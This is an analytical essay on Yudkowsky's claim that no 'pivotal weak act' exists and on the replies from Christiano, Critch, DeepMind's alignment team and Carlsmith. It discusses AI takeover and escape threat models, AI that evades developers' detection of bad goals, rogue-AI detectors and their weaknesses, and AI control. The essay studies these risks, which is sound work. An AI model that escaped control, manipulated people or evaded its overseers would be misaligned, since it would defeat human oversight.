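# "No pivotal weak acts": Yudkowsky's Lethality 7 and the replies to it

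## What Yudkowsky claimed and the argument behind it

A pivotal weak act is a hypothetical action that uses an AI too limited to be dangerous, whatever its goals, to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If such an act exists, humanity could get through the most dangerous years without first learning how to make a very powerful AI safe. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that none exists.

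Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. On 5 June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which gives 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Readers have cited its points by number ever since, and item 7 is the claim that there are no pivotal weak acts. He fairly described the essay as "a poorly organized list of individual rants", and the argument for item 7 is spread across several nearby items.

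Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of the argument, which is easier to follow in places, in a debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, about how hard the problem is. They debated in a chat channel on 5 and 8 September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator, and MIRI published the transcript that November. It contains most of the parts of item 7, including its best-known example.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though Yudkowsky usually has in mind something well beyond that. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky's own standard for alignment is low. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal act is an action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI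 that destroys the world. It ends the acute risk period, the time during which somebody could build a world-destroying AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A system is passively safe if its abilities are too limited for it to do harm, whatever its goals.

### The three conditions in item 7

MIRI's site has an unaltered copy of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky begins item 7 by saying that nobody "in this community", meaning the people who discuss AI risk where he does, has managed to name a pivotal weak act. He says this is because "nothing like that exists".

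Such an act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be weak enough to be passively safe. The act must be powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And it must be something people cannot already do without the AI.

Under that last condition, a plan for governments to end the danger with tools they already have would not count. It might be an excellent plan, but it would not show that a weak AI is useful. The "year" is approximate. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky puts the interval before the next developer destroys the world at six months, two years or three years. An act that held for only a year would not satisfy him unless somebody used the year to arrange something better.

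### From the race to the pivotal act

The argument starts from competition. In item 4 Yudkowsky points out that GPUs, the processors used to train AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If every large developer held back, he argues, smaller ones would still get there later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He adds that some of the large laboratories had leaders who scorned all talk of AGI safety. He had told Ngo that the best case was a window of three months to two years in which only a few actors have AGI and can still choose not to scale it up.

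In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer cannot remove the danger by building only weak systems, a problem he earlier called the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. A sponge is very passively safe, he writes, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the laboratory of the company now called Meta, stands in the list for any developer that is less careful and a few months behind. When people ask why AI could not be confined to some harmless-sounding task, he finds that nearly always either the task in fact takes dangerous ability or doing it leaves FAIR free to carry on. The second reply depends on a forecast about what weak systems can change. In a later conversation with Ngo about the economic effects of AI before AGI, Yudkowsky expected only "marginally new things", meaning industries that stay mostly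 human and add one task that the machine does better.

So whoever gets to AGI first has to use it to stop the others. Yudkowsky argues this in item 6, where he asks for "some single very large thing". In item 7 he takes it as given that safety has to come from one such act, an idea the researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch both object to.

His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". In the 2021 version, self-replicating, molecular-scale machines spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. He does not propose doing this. He says every act that would be large enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public will consider, so he chose one he could disown. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the rough level of power needed. The overestimate is deliberate, because if burning GPUs took exactly the minimum power needed, it would be the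 correct plan and he could not deny advocating it. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking whether the method could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail as soon as someone asks this question.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had another act in mind, easier to align and equally unacceptable to the public, but he did not say what it was, so nobody else can check how mild the overestimate is. If the real minimum were far below burning GPUs, item 7 would lose much of its force.

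### Why a sufficient AI would not be weak

Yudkowsky's central argument in item 7 is that people cannot end the danger now because they would be acting against others who do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as they are. The AI therefore has to supply something that people could not work out themselves and were not close to working out. An AI that can do that on a problem of this size is too capable for weakness to make it safe.

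Soares gave part of the reasoning in his summary of the 2021 debate. He wrote that saving the world seems to take a long sequence of clever actions, since people could just get started if a short sequence of simple ones were enough. A plan that can force events into a narrow outcome must include ways of correcting course when obstacles come up. On this view, the plan itself is dangerous, regardless of what kind of system produced it, because the same competence could steer events towards almost any outcome. People who tried to stop or redirect the plan would be one more obstacle to correct for.

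Yudkowsky's argument passes quickly over two steps. One is the assumption that when people cannot do something, it is because they cannot figure out how. People sometimes fail at a task because they have too few workers or too little time. In those cases, an AI that did known kinds of work a thousand times faster might help a great deal without out-thinking anyone. Yudkowsky does not address this possibility in item 7.

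The other is the step from "better than people" to "dangerous". Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades and threaten no one. When Ngo made this point about existing systems in general, Yudkowsky agreed at once. He worries about breadth. In item 8 he argues that abilities carry over from one task to similar ones, as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he thinks every sufficient act draws on abilities that carry over into dangerous ones. He told Ngo he would be wrong if designing molecular factories posed no challenges different in kind from protein folding. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is plainly harmless, and in that case perhaps a successor could safely design the factories. He did not believe the two problems were that similar, but this is an engineering question that could turn out either way.

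He made a similar concession about mathematics. If a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would by itself save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that, because he thought a superhuman theorem-prover might be built without the general abilities he fears. His deliberately far-fetched example was aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He knew of no pivotal act that needed only a theorem-prover.

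Two further items deal with what follows if he is right. In item 9 Yudkowsky writes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it at a level where it could kill everybody, so they would have to rely on its design, rather than its weakness, to keep it from doing so. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which avoids meltdown only as long as somebody maintains the properties that prevent one.

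In item 11, Yudkowsky rejects the plan of training an AI on tasks that are cheap and harmless enough to repeat millions of times, then using the resulting ability for the pivotal act. If the ability doesn't generalize far beyond the training tasks, he argues, the AI can't build something like nanotechnology, and a million failed attempts at training it to do so would be too expensive. If the ability does generalize that far, the AI's alignment must generalize equally far, into situations where nobody has tested it. He adds that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, "because people will notice". In item 30 he also denies that a pivotal act could come from a plan that people could check for themselves before carrying it out.

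### Candidates he rejected

Yudkowsky's one example of a safe proposal that falls short is "improving public epistemology by setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter", where it would supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. GPT-4 had not been released in June 2022, so the example is a guess about a system somewhat better than those of the day. ChatGPT came out that November, as MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) recalls, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of the institute's staff more than they had expected. Yudkowsky assumes that the system would be passively safe and says that the result would be "cool". But he argues that it would not stop FAIR from destroying the world, and that if someone else stopped FAIR, an open-source group would do so a year later. He takes for granted that better public argument would not eventually lead to laws that bind developers.

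Ngo had offered two candidates in 2021. The first was monitoring every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could run a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strict enough to work was politically infeasible, and that any feasible monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked what the AI was for, and why monitoring shouldn't start immediately if it would work.

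Ngo's other candidate was evidence or argument so compelling that it would scare the main decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky classed this as superhuman manipulation, "just about the worst domain to try to align". The Twitter example also involves persuasion by AI. Yudkowsky sees nothing useful between weak persuasion, which he expects to be harmless but to change too little, and strong persuasion, which he expects to work but to need an AI that can manipulate people better than any person can.

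He may be right, but he gave each of these proposals only a few sentences. Ngo said that geopolitics was not the best use of their time and went back to discussing the nature of intelligence. The political half of the argument, about how much it would take to stop other developers, got much less scrutiny in 2021 than the half about minds.

### The claim as an inequality

Yudkowsky writes no formula, but his claim paraphrases easily into one. Let *E* be the least ability with which an AI could end the acute risk period, and let *S* be the greatest ability at which an AI is still passively safe. Then item 7 amounts to

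*E* > *S*.

A pivotal weak act must also be something people cannot do today, so if *H* is what they can manage without AI, *E* must be greater than *H*. The act would therefore need *H* < *E* ≤ *S*, meaning that people could not do it alone but an AI that is still harmless could. Yudkowsky holds that *E* is greater than *S*, so no act fits.

The formula simplifies by treating ability as a single scale. The imagined theorem-prover is far better than people at proving theorems but helpless at most other tasks. A more careful version would be that no combination of abilities is both sufficient to end the acute risk period and harmless whatever the system's goals. The inequality is still useful for identifying possible objections. A critic can argue that ending the danger takes less ability than Yudkowsky supposes, or that AI remains harmless up to a higher level of ability.

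Weak AI may still be useful even if Lethality 7 is true. In item 3, Yudkowsky says that people can learn all sorts of things from systems too weak to kill them. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turn out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he denies that they will find those methods in time and get them right on the first attempt that matters.

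### The later wording, and the kind of claim this is

MIRI's site also has a revised edition of *AGI Ruin*, which the institute last updated on 21 May 2025. Items 6 and 7 of this edition use the term "pivotal use" instead of "pivotal act", though the argument is the same. Item 7 therefore ends with the claim that there are no "pivotal weak uses". Items 11 and 30 still use "act".

Another edit to item 7 matters a little more. The original sentence was about why nobody "in this community" had named a pivotal weak act. The revised sentence drops "in this community", which extends the claim to everyone.

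Yudkowsky claims that no pivotal weak act exists, so one good example would refute him. He offers no proof. He relies partly on a general argument that stopping every other AGI project in the world as it is takes a lot of power, and that so much power is not harmless. He also relies on failed searches, saying in item 11 that pivotal weak acts are unknown "not for want of people looking for them". The general argument depends on how much power is required, which he illustrates but does not calculate. The weight of the searches depends on who looked, how hard, and whether they would have published what they found, and Yudkowsky reports none of this. By his own description, people are unwilling to publicly discuss the acts that would work, and he has kept his own preferred candidate to himself, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence here than it would be on most questions.

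## The reply that many modest measures can replace one decisive act

On 19 June 2022, two weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Paul Christiano posted *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He shares much of Yudkowsky's picture and thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. But in his fifth disagreement he calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because the risk can fall a long way without any particular act being pivotal, and he does not try to name a weak one.

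### Christiano's case against the single act

Christiano expects aligned AI systems to lower the risk in several ways at once. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Christiano gives no examples of free energy here, but badly secured computers that a rogue AI could take over would fit, and so would profitable work that nobody is doing yet. Once ordinary AI systems have closed the security holes and taken the work, a rogue AI has less room to grow.

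These measures don't require one developer to overpower another. An AI that only finds security holes could not melt the world's GPUs, but each hole it finds is one fewer for a rogue system to use. A hundred companies can run such an AI at the same time.

Christiano's sixth disagreement is about politics. In many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses, a laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning overwhelming hard power, and uses it for something limited, such as restricting who can have powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how forcefully governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan is.

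Christiano grants that getting governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still thinks it is much more likely than survival is by Yudkowsky's own estimates. He argues that someone would need extreme confidence about the details of the policy situation to prefer the laboratory's route, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

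Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. A reader asked him whether the nearest authority would arrest the team that melted the GPUs and confiscate its AI. He agreed that melting GPUs was unrealistic, and added that he did not see how anyone would get into position to carry out a pivotal act in anything like the current world, even leaving alignment aside. So he does not think a pivotal act is likely, but he thinks nothing smaller would work. The comparison of odds does not refute that, because a political success that only postponed the disaster would not count as survival.

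Some of Christiano's agreements with Yudkowsky also make his reply less reassuring. In agreement 12, he calls "Don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem that needs geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the pressure to defect was much smaller. He thinks the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the risk. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

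In Agreement 10, Christiano says he sees no strong technological hurdle around human level and thinks AI could very easily go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority of it over a few years. Modest measures would therefore have to arrive quickly and keep working on systems much stronger than the ones people designed them for.

### What modest measures buy

An invented example shows how far such measures can go. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody builds an AI that destroys the world. Five independent measures then come into force (better computer security, a licensing law, a treaty on large training runs and so on), and each cuts the remaining risk by 30%. The annual risk becomes

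0.20 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4%. Without the measures, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. With all five it is about 71%. Any one of them alone would have raised it only to 22%. The figures are not Christiano's, but they illustrate his claim that the risk can fall greatly although no single act was pivotal.

But over fifty years, the chance of survival with all five measures is only 18%. Even a small annual risk eventually brings disaster if it stays constant. In Yudkowsky's terms, the acute risk period has not ended, because somebody could still build the AI in any year. He asked that a pivotal act suspend AGI development indefinitely, until somebody chooses to unlock it, rather than cause a brief and costly delay.

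Delay can still be valuable. In the example, the average wait before disaster rises from five years to about thirty, and people can use those years. One reader made this point to Yudkowsky about a much cruder measure, destroying every semiconductor factory on Earth. The reader argued that, for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would multiply the time for solving alignment by five to twenty.

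More measures could follow the first five. If the risk were 20% in the first year and one more 30% cut arrived every year after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 49%. The acute risk period would end gradually, without any single act ending it. But the underlying danger may grow too. If better algorithms and cheaper chips raised it by 43% a year, one new measure a year would only hold the risk steady, and Christiano's claims about speed make such growth a real possibility. Assuming that the measures are independent is also generous, because one very capable AI might defeat several of them at once, as might one large country that withdrew from a treaty.

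### Critch's pivotal process

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wants a change large enough to end the danger, but he objects to having one actor make it.

Critch had written against pivotal acts earlier in 2022, after hearing dozens of people conclude from the race to AGI that the first group to build a safe one should use it to destroy the others' hardware. He agreed that some other project would probably cause human extinction if the world let them all continue, but he denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first, and can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

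A demonstration of this kind differs from the persuasion Yudkowsky had rejected in his debate with Ngo. Manipulating ministers takes superhuman social skill, whereas breaking into a test network in front of them takes only skill at breaking in, and the ministers can ask their own experts to check the result. If the AI was too limited to do wider harm, and governments responded by stopping dangerous projects for good, the demonstration would come close to being a pivotal weak act. The AI would have supplied evidence that people could not produce without it. It is doubtful that governments would respond this way, and Christiano's pessimism about institutions counts against Critch on this point.

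Most of Critch's objection concerns what happens long before anyone carries out a pivotal act. A laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people willing to do that, or at least tolerate it. Critch predicts that these people will distrust other institutions and, as the staff grows and turns over, each other. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder to build the technology first.

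In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, dated 17 June 2022, Critch also warns the laboratory's chief executive that employees willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might sneak out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their employer. All of this is prediction, because Critch had no case to examine. He believed that no successful AGI laboratory was planning such an act on its own.

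Critch agrees with Yudkowsky's claim in the first part of item 7 that no pivotal weak act exists. He finds the rest of the item less convincing and says it could be read as advocating that developers use AI to burn other people's GPUs. Yudkowsky concludes from the first part that somebody has to align an AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act, whereas Critch concludes that nobody should try to bring about the whole change alone, because anything that could do so would be unsafe.

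He proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about an equally large change in separate steps. His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters is kept ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions.

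Critch thinks the process is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because it does not keep alarming people about a lone actor with drastic plans. He does not say that humanity will manage it, and he asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

A trade-off described by a reader of his first post suggests that he can consistently accept that no pivotal weak act exists and still hope for this. Unlimited technical ability or unlimited political power would be enough alone, and having more of one reduces the need for the other. So *E*, the least ability with which an AI could end the acute risk period, falls as more governments and companies cooperate. Yudkowsky's claim that *E* is greater than *S*, the limit of passive safety, assumes opponents who do not want to be stopped. With enough cooperation, *E* might drop below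 *S*, or even below *H*, in which case people could end the danger without any special AI. Item 7 would then still be true of an uncooperative world, but it would matter much less.

### The demand for details

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's second post. He thought the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left its enforcement vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's systems to be unhackable. He also asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse emitters, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He explained that he said "burn all GPUs" to admit frankly that such plans are scary.

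Other readers tried to work out the engineering. One argued that every design for a detector of rogue AI has a serious flaw:

- An imprecise detector that fires readily would shut down computers everywhere.
- An imprecise detector that fires reluctantly would probably miss a rogue AI.
- A precise detector that never receives updates would have to be right without anyone testing it on the newest AI.
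- A precise detector with regular updates would give a rogue AI a way in, through the people and machines that supply them.

A commenter who had spent a career working on hardware and software systems was more hopeful about keeping attackers out, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any specific behaviour a machine could check for.

Yudkowsky's complaint is fair. The immune system needs worldwide monitoring, and somebody has to deal with the countries that refuse it. As Critch says, the same system might well be less frightening if many states ran it than if one company did. But that only helps if some workable process exists, and Critch's example cannot show that one does, because he asks readers to assume that the example is adequate.

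Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives the longest defence of pivotal acts in the thread. He welcomes the idea of pivotal processes and says people should choose one if it turns out to be the option most likely to succeed. But he opposes making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argues that even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it carefully beforehand.

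Bensinger also thinks that extra steps and extra actors add points of failure and make a plan's flaws harder to spot. He expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of being invented unless something prevents it, and he expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Any unnecessary hurdle for the careful projects therefore seems to him "like suicide". He distinguishes an option that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. He writes that the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic reduced the harm that tests could cause, but that the lack of testing did much more harm.

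The act he has in mind is less destructive than burning GPUs. An AGI would help build fast, accurate computer emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then track AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This plan is not a counterexample to item 7, because it starts with an AGI that can build the emulations.

A commenter closer to Critch's view objected that people who think in terms of pivotal acts never consider small shifts that might add up, such as a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. The commenter gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance.

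### The view from DeepMind

On 12 August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team had rated the items on Yudkowsky's list and commented on them anonymously, speaking for themselves rather than for DeepMind.

Item 6, which says that a pivotal act is necessary, was one of the four items they rejected most. They agreed that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but not that a small number of actors would do it through a discrete, unilateral action. One of them listed uses for an AGI that seemed better, including getting people to adopt stronger restrictions, explaining the risks of misalignment and coming up with better regulation. This researcher expected the vast majority of the world to oppose building a tremendously ambitious AGI, in which case the people trying to prevent it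 would represent the larger population rather than a tiny group solely responsible for saving the world.

Item 7 was among the most divisive, and agreement with it depended on what "pivotal" meant. The post prints comments on it from only four of the eight respondents, so they don't show how the whole group divided. Three agreed conditionally: one if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", another if the bar is to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and the third "with caveats about cooperation". The fourth disagreed, and thought there might be engineering solutions that do not involve high general-purpose agency, or that do not require anyone to deploy even narrow AI.

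A solution without any AI would not refute Yudkowsky, because his third condition excludes anything people can already do for themselves. The survey's summary of item 7 leaves that condition out, and some respondents worked from the summaries, although all had read the original list at some point. The researchers also noticed that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and wished they had asked for separate ratings of agreement and importance to the risk. Critch would have needed both to express his view of item 7.

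Comments on nearby items suggest what the doubters were hoping for. One respondent thought people could end the acute risk period by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI, without any system having dangerous abilities. Another thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might end the period or gain more time. A comment on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is relevant to Critch's hope of convincing outsiders. This respondent wrote that if researchers showed conclusively that an existing prototype was trying to kill people, it would dramatically change the conversation among researchers, laboratories and the wider world.

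Krakovna explained the team's objection in a January 2023 interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*. She said that deploying an AGI to stop everyone else from deploying one is itself very risky, and that the idea of a pivotal act assumes there is no other way. She traced that assumption to MIRI's pessimism about whether developers can coordinate to slow down or agree on safety standards.

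She returned to the survey in a review comment around the end of 2023. She expected the ratings to hold for the current team, or to have shifted somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, but she had not asked again. Progress on AI governance and broad endorsement of the risks that year had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. She had hoped that other groups would run the same survey, but apparently none had.

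In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna puts the chance that AI causes extinction over the next 15 years at around 10%, or about 0.7% a year if spread evenly. Her estimate presumably already allows for some of the precautions she expects people to take. But if the annual risk in the invented example started at 0.7% instead of 20%, the same five measures would leave a 94% chance of surviving fifty years instead of 18%.

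## The reply that limited AI can do the hard technical work

Critch hoped to make the task easier by dividing it among many institutions. Another reply is that the task is about as large as Yudkowsky says, since people do have to learn how to align very powerful AI, but that AI can do much of the research, or speed it up, while it is still too limited to overthrow anyone. In terms of the earlier inequality, AI would reach the useful level of ability before the dangerous one.

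### Christiano's gradual route

Christiano holds this view as well as the one about modest measures. It appears in several of the 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, most of which he states without argument.

In disagreement 4 he says that AI will improve itself by doing research and development much as people do, and will get better at it gradually. He sees no threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself" and pulls far ahead of everyone else. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting explosive self-improvement before AI makes superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research. The order matters because people would have a great deal of AI help with alignment if those contributions came first, and almost none if the explosion did.

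In disagreement 7, Christiano says that AI systems will contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly too. He grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI would. But he argues that self-improvement need not lead quickly to lethally dangerous AI, since the same systems would speed up both AI research and alignment research.

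AI may not speed up capabilities and alignment research equally. A reviewer of Christiano's post suggested that goals could be much easier to specify formally for AI research than for alignment research, which would also make training data easier to produce. One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* added that developers can recover from a failure in capabilities research and try again, which may not be true of alignment. Suppose, for example, that dangerous AI is ten years away at today's pace, and AI then makes capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster. The danger arrives after one year, by which time alignment researchers have done three years' worth of work instead of ten.

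In disagreement 15, Christiano expects developers to train AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved and later with fewer. He reads item 11 as Yudkowsky's rejection of a different plan, in which developers train one system on a million harmless tasks and then ask it to build nanotechnology by itself. Christiano thinks nobody would do this. A commenter who agreed with nearly all of the post thought Christiano had misread item 11. The commenter took Yudkowsky's point to be that any system able to build nanotechnology has learned the general core of intelligence and will kill people once they ask it to try. Dividing the project into small tasks answers this objection only if no part of the project, and no combination of parts, needs that general core.

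### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the idea at more length in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the work of improving AI further. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can already use safely to improve their defences and understanding, which lets them safely use somewhat stronger AI, and so on. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

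He cares most about using AI for alignment research, but he has many other uses in mind. AI could prove large amounts of software secure, watch for rogue systems, forecast risks, and help rival states design agreements that each can verify. Like Christiano, he thinks none of these has to be decisive on its own, and he calls the combination a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

Carlsmith's main concept is a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can radically improve safety but does not have the option of disempowering humanity. He calls the opposing position the "no sweet spot view", which is close to item 7 but not quite the same. Carlsmith asks what AI could do against people's countermeasures, such as monitoring and hardened computers, while Yudkowsky asks whether the AI is harmless because it is weak. A system that could escape from a careless laboratory might be unable to escape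 from a well-guarded one, so better security widens Carlsmith's sweet spot, and AI can help to build that security. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that security that must never fail is the sort of actively maintained safety he compares to a nuclear core in item 9.

Radically improving safety is also less than ending the acute risk period. The sweet spot could exist and item 7 could still be true.

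Carlsmith does not claim to know that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would spend long enough in it to benefit. His plan requires them to reach it and stay there for as long as possible, which again raises the political problem of getting everyone to stop advancing. He says that people who race toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism". He still thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up now on using AI for safety, because AI will do more and more of the world's research, and alignment researchers who rely on human labour alone will probably run out of time.

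### Speed, numbers and cost

Item 7 assumes that people fail at a task because they can't figure out how to do it, but they may only be too slow, too few or too expensive. Many engineers have the skills to check software for security holes, for example, but there are far too few of them to check all the world's software.

Christiano relies on this gap in disagreement 22. He expects AI's speed and low cost to transform the world well before AI needs a superhuman understanding of it. He originally added that these advantages would make human contributions to alignment obsolete at that stage, but withdrew the claim when a commenter questioned it. He still thinks AI's contribution might be large compared with the human one.

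Adding more teams and making each team think faster help in different ways. Suppose a research programme would take one team twenty years, and a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before. A thousand such teams working in parallel would still need about two years. If each team also thought a hundred times faster, the thinking would take about a week, although any experiments would still run at their usual speed. None of this requires an idea that a human researcher could not have had.

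So the inference fails as Yudkowsky states it, but his conclusion may still be true. A thousand researchers of ordinary talent could do a great deal of harm if they worked day and night at a hundred times human speed, copied themselves at will and shared the same bad goals. The same speed and numbers that make them useful for research would help them break into computers, make money and hire people.

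One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that AI does not have to outthink humanity's geniuses. Agents that people can trust with research tasks lasting about a year would be enough, the critic argued, and thousands of them together would be smarter than any genius. The critic asked whether a thousand emulations of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. Perhaps they would not, but a passively safe system is harmless whatever it wants, while the safety of this plan depends on the researcher being trustworthy. The plan therefore needs an AI that somebody has already aligned to some degree, so the reply no longer relies on weakness alone. Aligning such an AI may be far easier than aligning a superintelligence, and much of the disagreement is about how much easier.

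In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed a limit that might keep a capable AI somewhat weak. He imagined an AI trained to do experiments lasting hours or days, which would reason well over that time but become incoherent if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky accepted short attention as one of several tactics for reducing the danger, but didn't think it would be enough to make the AI safe. He pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model whose attention span, as he remembered it, had increased from about 380 units of text in training to about 4,000 in use.

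### AI-assisted alignment research

Judging a proposed pivotal weak act means asking what abilities the AI would need, whether an AI with those abilities would be passively safe, and whether the result would end the acute risk period. Near the start of the debate, Ngo proposed alignment research as a candidate, with an AI making progress on alignment faster than people can.

Yudkowsky thought this was among the worst choices. He would rather have a superintelligence that only engineers molecular machines, which he already considers lethally dangerous, than one that has to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. His reason, given in item 8, is that a system that understands how training shapes an AI's goals, and how developers try to detect bad ones, knows most of what it would need to evade the developers or build a successor of its own. Developers cannot train it to have the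 first kind of knowledge without the second, so they would have to make it unwilling to misuse what it knows.

Christiano gives a partial answer in disagreement 25. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano thinks the AI could well become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulation, because developers will train it mainly for research, give it research tools and set many copies to work together. That would make it less dangerous in one respect, but it would not remove the overlap between alignment research and AI research, which worries Yudkowsky most.

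The ability required may be lower than Yudkowsky assumes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025), Carlsmith sets the goal of building an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", from "minimum viable product". He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the MVP first and use its help with the rest. He also expects any AI capable of taking control from humanity to be capable of expert alignment research. If he is right, AI will be able to do the research by the time it can take control. But it could gain both abilities at once, which would leave no safe period for using it to do the research.

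In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the target, writing that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem either and, if it were honest, would say so. They think the problem takes an AI that exceeds humanity's geniuses, which nobody should build or trust before solving alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for merely human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Fast human-level AI researchers might supply the hundred years of thought, but they could not supply the retries, which he seems to consider more important. In a comment on a later review of Christiano's post, he wrote that guessing the answer is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems.

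Even if limited AI solved alignment completely, that alone would not end the acute risk period. If a laboratory publishes a method that reliably aligns a superintelligence, a careless rival can still ignore it. Somebody has to use an aligned system to stop the rival, or governments have to make everyone use the method. Alignment research is therefore preparation for a pivotal act or process, and counts as one only if those further steps are easy.

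### Whether people can check the work

AI-assisted research is of little use if nobody can tell whether the results are right. In disagreement 19, Christiano writes that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that a plan people could not have made will depend on facts they don't know, so they won't be able to work out its consequences. He adds that if they can foresee every effect of the AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

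Item 30 is too strong as a general rule. A person who cannot factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. In item 36, Yudkowsky's example of an incomprehensible design is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century, who would not see from the plans why the air comes out cold. They could still build it, switch it on and feel the air, but they could not learn that way whether the coolant would poison them if it leaked. Testing a method for aligning superintelligence by switching the system on would be catastrophic if the method failed.

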